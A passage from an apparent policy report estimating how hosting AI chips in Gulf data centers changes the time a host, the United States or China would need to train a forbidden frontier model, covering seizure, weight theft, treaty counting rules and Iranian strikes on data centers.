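The engineers matter most at first. Their absence lengthens the restart and lowers utilisation, u, for the whole run. National teams have trained models before, but *EngGPT2* took only 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and the largest *Thomson* model 4.6 × 10²³. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be more than 2,000 times larger than either. If the remaining staff reached 21 percent utilisation instead of 40, the run on 500,000 chips would take 44 days instead of 23, a delay shorter than the assumed restart. On 35,000 chips, the same drop in utilisation would add about ten months.

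A Gulf state could replace some of the lost staff by offering very high salaries. But it could not easily advertise the jobs before the seizure without raising suspicion, and foreign engineers who joined afterwards might face prosecution at home.

An embargo on spare parts would wear a site down over several years but would not prevent a first run. In the study of Nvidia chips cited earlier, the operator replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Even at ten times that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would lose about 1,600 a year, and the 331-day run would take roughly a week longer. Cables, pumps, power supplies and network switches also fail, and one broken part can stop a whole job until the staff restart it from the last saved copy. The host could take replacements from idle racks.

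Similarly, software already installed on the machines keeps working without the maker's support, unless it has to contact an outside server to renew a licence. NVIDIA says Mission Control, its product for managing GB300 sites, delivers operating expertise as software. Losing Mission Control would make the site harder to run, and losing security updates would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to get in, but neither would stop a training run that has already started.

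None of the published arrangements gives the supplier a remote off-switch. If the chips had one that the host could not bypass, N would fall to zero and the host would be in the same position as a country with no chips.

Stopping future deliveries would not affect the first run either, but the host would fall further behind each year, because it would keep the chips it seized while everyone else's supply grew. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a run that matches the frontier today would be a fifth of the frontier's size after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. A host that wants to stay among the leading AI powers would therefore lose far more than it gained by seizing the chips. But the embargo would come too late to stop a host that only wants to exceed a fixed limit once, perhaps to build a particular weapon.

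### Cutting off access to models

The supplier can also quickly cut off a host's access to AI models that run abroad. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

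The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) dates the controls from 12 June to 30 June. They lasted 18 days, which is shorter than the fastest frontier-sized run in the table.

The order shows that Washington can act quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how a dispute with a single host would unfold. The order affected all of Anthropic's customers, including those in the United States, because the company could not separate them. A targeted cut-off would do less damage in the United States and so be easier to sustain. It would also be easier to evade, since people in the host country could open accounts through intermediaries elsewhere.

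Losing these models would slow a breakout mainly by taking away AI help with engineering, such as writing training code and finding faults in the cluster. The host could switch to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it would keep any copies it had already made even if the developer withdrew the model.

These models are behind the best closed ones, but they can sometimes complete the same tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. If the forbidden capability is an AI that can break into weakly defended networks,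 a host could already have a rough version without training a model or seizing any chips.

### Model weights already on site

All the totals so far assume that the host has to train its own model. It may not need to. A company that serves a model from a data center has to load the weights into the chips there, and Microsoft already uses its data centers in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It has not said which models run on the chips in the country and which answer from elsewhere. If the weights of a model with the forbidden capability are on the site, the training term disappears and the formula becomes

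T = time to take control + time to copy the weights + time to restart.

Copying the weights takes hours. The forum commenter guesses that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would fill 10 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Someone could also carry them out of the building on a few disks.

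Running the copied model takes few chips. A GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of fast memory, so a model this size would fit in one rack and leave half the memory for users' requests. The 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks, so a host that took both the site and the weights could run more than 480 copies of the model as soon as the machines were working again, with each copy handling many requests at once. Training a comparable model on the same chips would take the host 11 months.

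Further training also takes much less compute than training from scratch. *Thomson*'s models were built by further training existing ones, and the largest needed about 88,000 chip-hours on B200s, which would take two and a half hours if spread evenly over 35,000 chips. The example shows that adapting a strong model to a new purpose takes a negligible share of a large site's capacity, but it doesn't show how far a host could improve a stolen frontier model beyond its original abilities.

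The host could obtain a model's weights without seizing the data center. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among those who might steal weights from an overseas site. If an employee secretly copied them for the host, the site would keep working as usual, with every chip in place and no unusual training run to notice. The host could then run the model elsewhere, and the breakout could be complete before any detection method described earlier would trigger an alarm.

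Encryption is the main defence. NVIDIA says its GB300 generation can protect models inside the chip and on the links between chips while running at almost full speed. An owner who used this feature could encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines verified to be running approved software. If police then seized the site and cut the power, the readable copy in the chips' memory would be lost, and the copy on disk would be unreadable without the key.

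This works only if the host cannot get the key. At a site run by a US company, the company can hold the key abroad and refuse to release it again after a seizure. If G42 or another state-controlled operator holds the key, encryption protects the weights against outsiders but not against the host. Physical possession always helps an attacker, who can take a machine apart and try again as often as necessary. A company unwilling to depend on these protections could keep its most dangerous models out of the country and use the site for weaker ones.

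### The 2025 argument over location and control

When President Trump announced the Gulf agreements in May 2025, supporters and critics disagreed about whether the chips' location mattered as long as Americans controlled them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped negotiate the agreements, said they would lock in American technology in the region under rigorous security guarantees. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* expected the agreements to draw both Gulf states closer to the United States, provided that Washington enforced tight security. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) went further and described data centers and control over cloud services as instruments of American power in the Gulf.

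The best-argued criticism came from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in an essay that the newsletter ChinaTalk published with comments by its editor, Jordan Schneider. Mowshowitz accepted that the United States could in principle place many data centers in the Middle East without handing over the computing power, but he doubted that the agreements would achieve this. He pointed out that the hosts could at least cut the electricity at any time. Schneider thought Washington should have demanded an off-switch for American cloud companies, because the Gulf states would have no chips without American ones.

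Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility of the hosts trying to seize the chips, and noted it was unclear what rights the US government would have over their use. The answer also varies within the region, because the Emirati and Saudi projects differ considerably in how much operational control they leave to Americans, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

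By the formula, a host with a US-operated site on its soil needs 86 days for a frontier-sized run on 500,000 chips, while a host with no chips needs at least 388. Having the site on its soil therefore shortens the host's time by about ten months. Replacing the American operator with a state-owned one shortens it from 86 days to 30, or by about eight weeks. Measured in time alone, the critics were right that location matters more than operational control at a large site.

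With 35,000 chips, location and control each change the breakout time by about two months, and both matter less than the size of the site. The 35,000 chips licensed to G42 and the planned 5-gigawatt campus pose very different risks, though much of the 2025 debate treated the Gulf plans as one thing. If every building were filled with GB300s, the campus could complete a frontier-sized training run in about six days.

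The comparison also depends on how quickly the United States would learn of a seizure. A US cloud company would report one within hours, leaving almost the whole 86 days to respond. At a state-run site, a 30-day run could finish months before the next half-yearly report was due. Operational control adds only eight weeks to the breakout time at a large site, but it also means the United States would know about the seizure early enough to use that time.

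Cutting the electricity, the threat Mowshowitz mentioned, would give the host leverage over companies that depend on the site, which could be serious in a dispute with Washington. It would not help the host break out, because the host also needs power to train a forbidden model there.

The eight-week estimate also depends on the guess about how long the restart would take. If the host had prepared well and needed only two weeks, an American operator would add just ten days. If the company could permanently disable the machines from abroad, the host would gain only the buildings and the power supply. An assessor should therefore ask the operator what it could still do to the chips and the weights after its staff had left and the host had cut the network. A shutdown command could no longer reach the chips, but chips that need regular permission from abroad would still stop running.

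## Estimate how hosting changes breakout for the supplier and its rival

Chips that bring a host closer to breakout may also move the United States or China closer to it or further from it. The effect depends on where the chips would have gone without the hosting arrangement. American companies might have installed them in the United States, Nvidia might have sold them to another buyer, or they might never have been installed.

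### One site, several alternatives

Suppose a new site in the UAE has 500,000 GB300s, the reported yearly limit for the country, and the forbidden training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives a similar US share for 2025 and puts China's at 14 percent. The world stock was 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, so a 72 percent share would be about 14.5 million, equivalent to 5.8 million GB300s.

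ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 1.1 million GB300s. The total includes chips that Chinese companies rent over a network.

Neither country could put all its chips on a single run, because most are busy with other work. The estimates assume that each can spare a tenth of its existing chips, and that a country in control of the new site can use all of it. They also use the earlier speed of 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each GB300 and ignore the losses from splitting a run between continents. On these assumptions, controlling the new site would cut the time needed for the run from 20 days to 11 for the United States and from 103 days to 19 for China.

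| Where the chips would otherwise be | US time if it can count on the hosted site | US time if it cannot | China's time, without access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | Stays at 11 days | Rises from 11 to 20 days | Stays at 103 days |
| In a third country, beyond US control | Falls from 20 to 11 days | Stays at 20 days | Stays at 103 days |
| In China | Falls from 20 to 11 days | Stays at 20 days | Rises from 19 to 103 days |
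| Nowhere | Falls from 20 to 11 days | Stays at 20 days | Stays at 103 days |

Hosting chips in a third country can only shorten the US breakout time, unless the chips would otherwise have been in the United States, in which case hosting can only lengthen it.

Nine days either way would make little difference. Other states could hardly organise a response within 20 days, so at this limit they are exposed to a US breakout with or without the Gulf site. Hosting would matter more under a higher limit, because all the breakout times grow in proportion. For a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the site would make the difference between about 200 days and 107. Hosting would also matter more if a treaty had already cut the number of chips in the United States.

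### Which alternative is realistic

For chips that American companies own, the most likely alternative location is the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that speed affects its value more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs do. They estimate that a US project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, two months longer than the pre-war UAE figure given earlier. The US figure is the average of 18 months for sites that generate their own power and 30 months for sites that wait for a grid connection.

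A year's delay would cost the US site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. Overall, the same data center is worth about $350 million, or 3.5 percent, more in the UAE. That is enough to draw a company to Abu Dhabi, but a company that could not build there would be very unlikely to give up a $10 billion project in Texas.

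The war makes the United States even more attractive. If it delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by a tenth and added insurance costs, the UAE site would be worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. A longer war that delayed construction by a year would make it worth 7.8 percent less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and the site they model is too small for frontier training. But even a large error would leave the two countries close enough for a company to switch.

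This changes if the United States runs short of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company's main problem is a lack of power, not a surplus of chips. If a company has more chips than it can power at home, those it sends to Abu Dhabi might otherwise have sat in a warehouse. Hosting then adds to the total computing capacity in use while the shortage lasts. Brookings reports that some US counties have already suspended data center construction and that statewide bans are advancing in some legislatures, so such shortages could become more common. Gulf money may also pay for capacity that nobody else would have financed.

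G42 and Humain, by contrast, buy chips for themselves. If Washington had refused them the 35,000 chips each, Nvidia would probably have sold those chips to other customers, most of whom are in the United States. G42 and Humain would then have looked for another supplier, which worries supporters of the approvals. The Middle East Institute, for example, argued in January 2026 that codified security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese.

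Whether China could have filled the orders depends on their size. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the world added 25 million H100-equivalents in a year, somewhat more than its stock in March, and Nvidia made all of them, Huawei's output would still be under 1 million H100-equivalents, or 400,000 GB300-equivalents. Huawei could therefore have supplied 35,000 GB300-equivalents to a favoured customer, but not 500,000 a year.

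Chinese customers would also compete for those chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, describes the American assumption that Chinese demand would leave the country's chip makers little to export. Rhodium doubted that this shortage would last, citing reports that Huawei's manufacturer had doubled the share of its AI chips that were usable to 40 percent within a year. Even so, any Chinese chips sent to the Gulf would be unavailable in China, so this alternative would bring the host closer to breakout without US conditions while slightly delaying China's own.

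### What the United States can count on in a crisis

A US company's control of a site abroad helps the United States break out only if the host lets the forbidden training run continue. The company can start the run from California, but the host can cut the power as soon as it learns of the run or has a dispute with the US government. American planners might therefore count only part of the hosted capacity. If they counted half of the 500,000 chips, the US training time in the example would be 14 days.

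Brookings warns that dependence on foreign data centers could give host states leverage over American decisions, and that moving the capacity elsewhere would be costly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a major host to an oil exporter in OPEC, and think a host could cause real harm if it could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's chip supply offline. The 500,000 chips would be about 6 percent of the March 2026 stock.

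A replacement would take years, because on the Carnegie timelines even a 100-megawatt site in the United States needs about two years to start operating and another to reach full capacity. The company could prepare by keeping spare buildings and power connections at home, but then it would lose much of the benefit of going abroad. Brookings also compares this to Taiwan, where the concentration of chip factories has given the United States a strong interest in the island's security. If large training sites became concentrated in the Gulf, Washington might have to make new commitments to defend them.

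Electricity supply limits how much this dependence can grow. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The planned 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load, more than 5 percent of the region's output. Several campuses of that size would need a large expansion of the power supply.

### How China could gain while the host does not

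China can shorten its own breakout time without changing the host's. If Chinese companies rent a fifth of the new site, or 100,000 chips, and use them all for the forbidden run, China's training time falls from 103 days to 55. The host's breakout time stays at 30 days if a state-owned company runs the site and 86 if an American company does, because the host's police can still seize all 500,000 chips.

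Hosting causes this gain only if China could not have rented the same chips in Texas. The Carnegie Endowment's research on cloud access suggests that Chinese companies prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. An American-owned chip may therefore be more useful to China in Malaysia or the UAE than in Texas. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce this advantage if BIS can enforce it.

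Estimates of how much China gains from renting vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power. King projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026, while Epoch AI's customs data imply about 14 percent. With that larger base, the same rented chips would add about a fifth to China's total.

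Stolen model weights would help China more than rented chips would, since it could skip the training run. Brookings names faster progress by rivals, "especially China", as a possible result of such a theft. The same weights are usually stored in American data centers too, so a hosted copy adds to an existing risk by giving thieves one more place to try, and adds much more if that place is easier to break into.

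### Gan's model of a paused leader and its follower

A fixed training run is a simple target, but a rival also makes progress through research and by learning from others. Gan's model, introduced earlier, includes both. It assumes that the leader has paused under an agreement and that the follower secretly continues. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × gap.

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's existing work. Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent. If own research stays at a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, the follower catches up after

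T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

At first, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. It contributes less as the gap closes because less remains to copy, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With Gan's inputs, the formula gives almost 16 months.

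In the full model, the follower's research speeds up during the chase, partly because it has more chips every month and partly because better models help with research. This cuts the catch-up time to 12 months. Gan chose the follower's research speed and δ to reproduce that figure and the six-month lag, so the 12 months are not a finding. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

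The catch-up time falls during the pause to the 8.6 and 5.7 months given earlier, because computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A follower that starts to cheat after one year has four times the computing power it had at the beginning, so it does its own research twice as fast as it would have then. One that starts after two years does its research four times as fast.

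Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. Deterring cheating takes more inspection as the catch-up time gets shorter. Given assumed values for what each country gains from cooperation, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either side once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspections could still deter cheating at that point.

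These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements of the United States or China. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. The assumed growth also looks too fast. Epoch AI reports that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at that pace, the catch-up time would fall to 5.7 months in about three years rather than two.

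A follower that catches up may not stay ahead. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and reaches the final level of capability first. The catch-up time is a breakout time only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm.

### What hosted chips would do to the catch-up time

Gan does not model hosting, but its effect follows from the equations. In the model, extra chips for the follower work in the same way as the passage of time, because both increase its computing power. If hosting multiplies that computing power by k, the agreement ages at once by

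6 × log₂(k) months,

the time in which computing power would have grown by the same factor anyway. An increase of 60 percent, King's figure for rental, ages the agreement by about four months. The inspections would then become too expensive after 14.8 months instead of 18.9.

The table gives the catch-up times that result from solving Gan's equations with different inputs.

| Change for the follower | Cheating starts at once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
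|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gan's scenario) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Rents 100,000 hosted GB300s | 11.8 months | 8.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Has 60 percent more computing power | 10.8 months | 7.6 months | 4.9 months |
| Obtains a leaked model that closes half the gap | 8.5 months | 5.6 months | 3.5 months |

The leaked model helps the follower about as much as a year of growth in computing power. If the leak closed the whole gap, the follower would catch up immediately. For an agreement of this kind, keeping the most advanced weights out of a vulnerable data center therefore matters more than keeping Chinese customers out.

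The 100,000 rented chips have a much smaller effect here than in the earlier calculation, where they nearly halved China's time for a fixed training run. That calculation put all of them on one job, alongside the tenth of its own chips that China could spare. Gan's model adds them to China's total stock, which they increase by only 9 percent, and assumes diminishing returns to research. Rental therefore affects a limit on single training runs much more than a limit on overall capability.

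The United States can also cheat, and Gan measures its breakout as the time a secret program would need to match the progress an open one would make in its first 12 months. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Adding 500,000 hosted chips would increase US computing power by about 9 percent. This would have the same effect on breakout as the agreement being three weeks older, reducing the initial 12 months to 11.6. If the chips would otherwise have been in the United States, hosting them abroad would not cause this reduction.

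Hosting would have a larger effect if it permanently raised the growth rate of computing power. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the inspections would become too expensive after 10.9 months. But moving chips between countries doesn't raise world growth, and no published Gulf plan is large enough to double that growth rate.

### Whose chips they are under a cap

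If a treaty limited how many AI chips each country could have, the parties would need to decide which country's limit applies to a chip hosted abroad. International law offers no single answer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that the country where a data center is located, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over it. States commonly base such claims on territory, but they can also claim authority over their own companies abroad.

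The choice of counting rule would change the totals considerably. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever they had installed it. A count by user would give different totals, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips.

Suppose American companies own 400,000 of the 500,000 chips and G42 owns the other 100,000, in line with the reported split for the UAE. Suppose also that American customers use 350,000, Chinese customers 100,000 and Emirati customers 50,000.

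| Chips count against | UAE | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The owner's state | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| The user's state | 50,000 | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Every state that could use them to break out | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

Counting chips against the host's limit is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only need to know where the chips are. But it encourages the great powers to install excess chips abroad and use them remotely. The United States could stay under its limit at home while its companies kept 400,000 more chips in Abu Dhabi, and China could do the same in Malaysia. If the host had not joined the treaty, the chips would not count against any country's limit.

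Counting chips against the owner's state closes that gap, but ownership can change without any change in who uses or runs the chips. An American company could free up room under the US limit by selling its chips to an Emirati company and renting them back. If American investors bought a majority of G42, its chips would immediately count toward the US limit, even if the same staff kept running them. The rule also ignores the host's ability to seize the chips and doesn't limit how many China can rent.

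Counting chips by who uses them would include those that Chinese users rent, but only if inspectors could see the operators' customer records. Idle chips would also not count toward any country's total, so a country could keep a large reserve abroad until it broke out.

The AI Diffusion Rule combined two of these approaches. It set national caps that counted chips by location. It also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, according to Rhodium Group, which would have limited American dependence on hosts.

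The most defensible rule for a treaty about breakout is to count each chip against every state that could quickly use it. The totals in the last row of the table add up to a million chips, although only 500,000 exist, because the same chip can count against more than one state. Each country's limit should reflect what it could do, and the UAE could seize all 500,000 chips while the United States could use the 400,000 its companies run. But hosting would use up the allowances of two or three countries at once, which would give governments a reason to keep chips at home, where a chip usually counts only once. They might also argue over what "quickly" means, so the treaty would need a fixed test, such as who holds the administrator passwords.

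All of these rules require good records. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which owners would report their chips and where they are, which would be enough for the first two rules. The others would also require the names of operators and large customers. The registry would have to cover small sites too. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that seven GB300s would exceed. It also treats chips in separate buildings as one cluster if they work on the same job, so a country can't avoid the threshold by spreading them out.

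A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of the problem, because a run above the limit would break the treaty wherever it took place. But governments could still dispute who was responsible. If an American developer trained a forbidden model on G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, the US could blame the site and the UAE could blame the developer. The treaty could prevent this by making the host state responsible for stopping the run, since its police can enter the building, and the developer's home state responsible for prosecuting the developer.

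## Account for attacks on the site

Every breakout time so far holds only if the hosted chips keep running. A state outside the arrangement can stop them by attacking the data center. Iran did this to several data centers in the Gulf in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and created "sparks and fire", according to the company's first account, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Within two days Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

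Amazon divides its data centers in each country into separate "availability zones", so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In the UAE, two of the three zones failed together. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banks and payment systems.

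Amazon's repair estimates grew quickly. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), by the outage monitor Pingoru, reproduces the company's updates on Bahrain. The estimate was "many hours" on the morning of 2 March, "at least a day" that afternoon, and "prolonged" by early on 3 March. At the end of April, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

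On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon was replacing the damaged UAE equipment and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions. By early December Amazon had not publicly announced a full reopening in either country.

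Outage records can understate how long the damage lasted. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days. But on 6 May the database company MongoDB, an Amazon customer, told its users in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their systems in Bahrain were not running and that they could not recover data held only there.

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's operations in Bahrain again in late March, and another strike followed in early April, one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies in the region, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A second zone failed in April, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

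On 21 July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, the Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* notes that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini or US governments had confirmed this. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that satellite images show damage at two sites, but not its severity. The strike did not affect customers because Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was already down.

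Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. On 3 April, a Revolutionary Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite imagery of the campus and promised its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian power plants and other civilian infrastructure. The Guard had named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including G42, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because Iran had already hit commercial data centers. No attack on the campus is publicly known.

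These events are weak evidence of how much AI computing power the Gulf lost, because Amazon's damaged sites sold general cloud services and the number of AI chips they held is not public. The events are better evidence of how a data center breaks and how long it stays broken.

### Power and cooling fail before the chips

Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators. Transformers, which convert high-voltage grid power to a level the site can use, usually stand outdoors. Cooling equipment also has to be partly outdoors, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Without cooling, chips shut down within minutes to avoid overheating.

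The equipment that supplies power also costs far less than the computing it supports. Humain's loan for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt is at most $373 million. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the cost of a complete gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion. An attacker who destroys about 1 percent of the investment can therefore make the rest temporarily unusable.

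Amazon has not published how long each part takes to replace. As a rough guide, American buyers in 2025 often waited two years or more for a large transformer, because manufacturers build them to order. Large generators could take a year or more, and industrial cooling units several months. An operator that has spares, or can buy equipment meant for another project, will replace parts much faster.

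Construction times suggest how long a full repair might take. Epoch AI allowed 150 days for fitting out a finished shell, and a new 100-megawatt site in the UAE took about 22 months to build before the war. A site whose walls survive might therefore need around five months once the parts arrive, and a destroyed one nearly two years. The outage in Bahrain has already lasted more than five months. Repair crews there had to wait for safe conditions, and each new strike could undo their work, so the length of the war may matter more than the delivery time of any part.

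An attack that cuts a site's power can delay breakout more than one that destroys some of its chips. The site with 500,000 GB300s used in the earlier estimates could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days. If a missile destroyed a tenth of the chips, the rest would need 26 days. If it instead destroyed the site's only substation, the chips would survive but the run could not start for months.

A site that loses power is as capable as before once power returns. Destroyed chips, however, have to be replaced, and the US government may have a say in whether American replacements are supplied. A host that has seized a site might be able to buy a Chinese transformer, but it would struggle to replace 500,000 Nvidia chips.

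### Does it still pay to build in the Gulf?

Just Security argues that the war could remove the economic case for building data centers in the UAE. Using assumptions it calls relatively conservative, it concludes that a data center there would probably earn less than one in the United States. It assumes that construction takes six months longer, that shipping problems raise building costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10 percent, and that war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending each year.

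In the Carnegie model described earlier, similar assumptions turned the UAE's 3.5 percent advantage into a 1.7 percent disadvantage. That is a difference of roughly $520 million on a site worth about $10 billion. If a six-month delay costs half as much as the year's delay in the US example, the delay accounts for about $275 million of the difference, and construction costs and insurance account for the rest.

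The insurance premium of 0.5 percent looks low. At Soliman's construction costs, it comes to $15 million to $25 million a year for 100 megawatts, which would cover an insurer's losses only if fewer than one insured site in 200 was destroyed each year. Amazon alone lost the use of one site in the UAE and several in Bahrain in 2026. One company's losses in one year of war are a poor basis for a long-run rate. If the premium were 5 percent, however, it would cost $150 million to $250 million a year and use up the pre-war advantage of $350 million in about two years.

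Soliman disagrees with the pessimists. He argues that a few successful strikes will not deter Gulf governments, because they invest for decades and treat AI as a national project. In many of the agreements the Gulf side also provides the capital, so the American companies have less to lose. Brookfield, an investment company, confirmed during the war that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. The UAE received its first batch of advanced chips in May, and satellite images showed construction continuing at Stargate UAE despite the fighting.

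Soliman wrote this in May, during the ceasefire and before the July strikes and Amazon's September announcement. American companies have been more hesitant than Gulf governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing a September Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The evidence is consistent with the host continuing to build while its main foreign customer waits. If OpenAI stayed away, more of the finished capacity might go to G42 and the UAE government, which would bring the site closer to the state-run type.

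The threat of attack may also change the kind of work companies do in the Gulf. Soliman emphasises that the Gulf is about 2,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so a data center there can answer Indian users in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The shorter delay matters for running finished models but hardly at all for training, which can happen almost anywhere. A company worried about missiles could therefore train at home and use its Gulf sites to serve customers. The host could then seize fewer chips, but the company would still have to store the model weights in the Gulf.

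### Air defence and hardening

Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 hit something, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. Gulf air defences therefore stopped about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones. Soliman concludes that protecting AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

That conclusion is too optimistic for a single site that an attacker badly wants to hit. If a share q of drones gets through and each drone's chance is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of n drones gets through is

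1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each drone has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through (q), the wartime average, 14 drones have about an even chance of getting at least one through, and 46 have a 90 percent chance. Iran launched more than a hundred times that many in under ten weeks. A drone that gets through must still hit something important, but much of the exposed equipment on a large site is important. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* notes that drones also let an attacker keep up the pressure cheaply while saving its better missiles for selected targets.

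Air defences dedicated to the site would help. If they let through only 1 percent of drones, the attacker would need about 230 for the same 90 percent chance. Soliman presents two options, defending the site itself or improving national coverage, and notes that protecting a whole country usually costs more. But interceptors assigned to a data center cannot protect a city or a power plant, so a host at war may move them.

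The operator can also make the site harder to disable. Soliman recommends backup power and cooling that keep part of the site running after a hit, earth banks around the buildings, and several sites instead of one huge campus. The UAE was considering underground data centers in September, and officials reportedly expect to spread the planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Brookings is sceptical of hardening because even expensive measures may not withstand a long series of drone attacks or the loss of the power stations that supply the site. A buried data center still needs an incoming power line and a way to release heat.

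Spreading the chips across several sites is probably the best protection against losing them all at once, although Amazon's experience shows that separate sites in a small country can fail together. It would also make verification harder, because inspectors would have more buildings to visit. Underground sites would be even harder to verify, because an operator might also hide or disguise the cooling equipment that satellite analysts rely on. A hardened site is also harder for other states to destroy if the host seizes it, so the measures that protect the chips from Iran would also protect a breakout by the UAE.

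### What an attack does to breakout time

An attack lengthens breakout time for every party relying on the site, but by different amounts. The table assumes the 500,000-chip site, with China renting 100,000 of the chips, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The other assumptions are the same as before. The middle column assumes that the outage lasts nine months, about as long as Bahrain's had lasted by early December, and that the party decides to break out on the day of the attack.

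| Party | Site working | No power for nine months | All chips destroyed |
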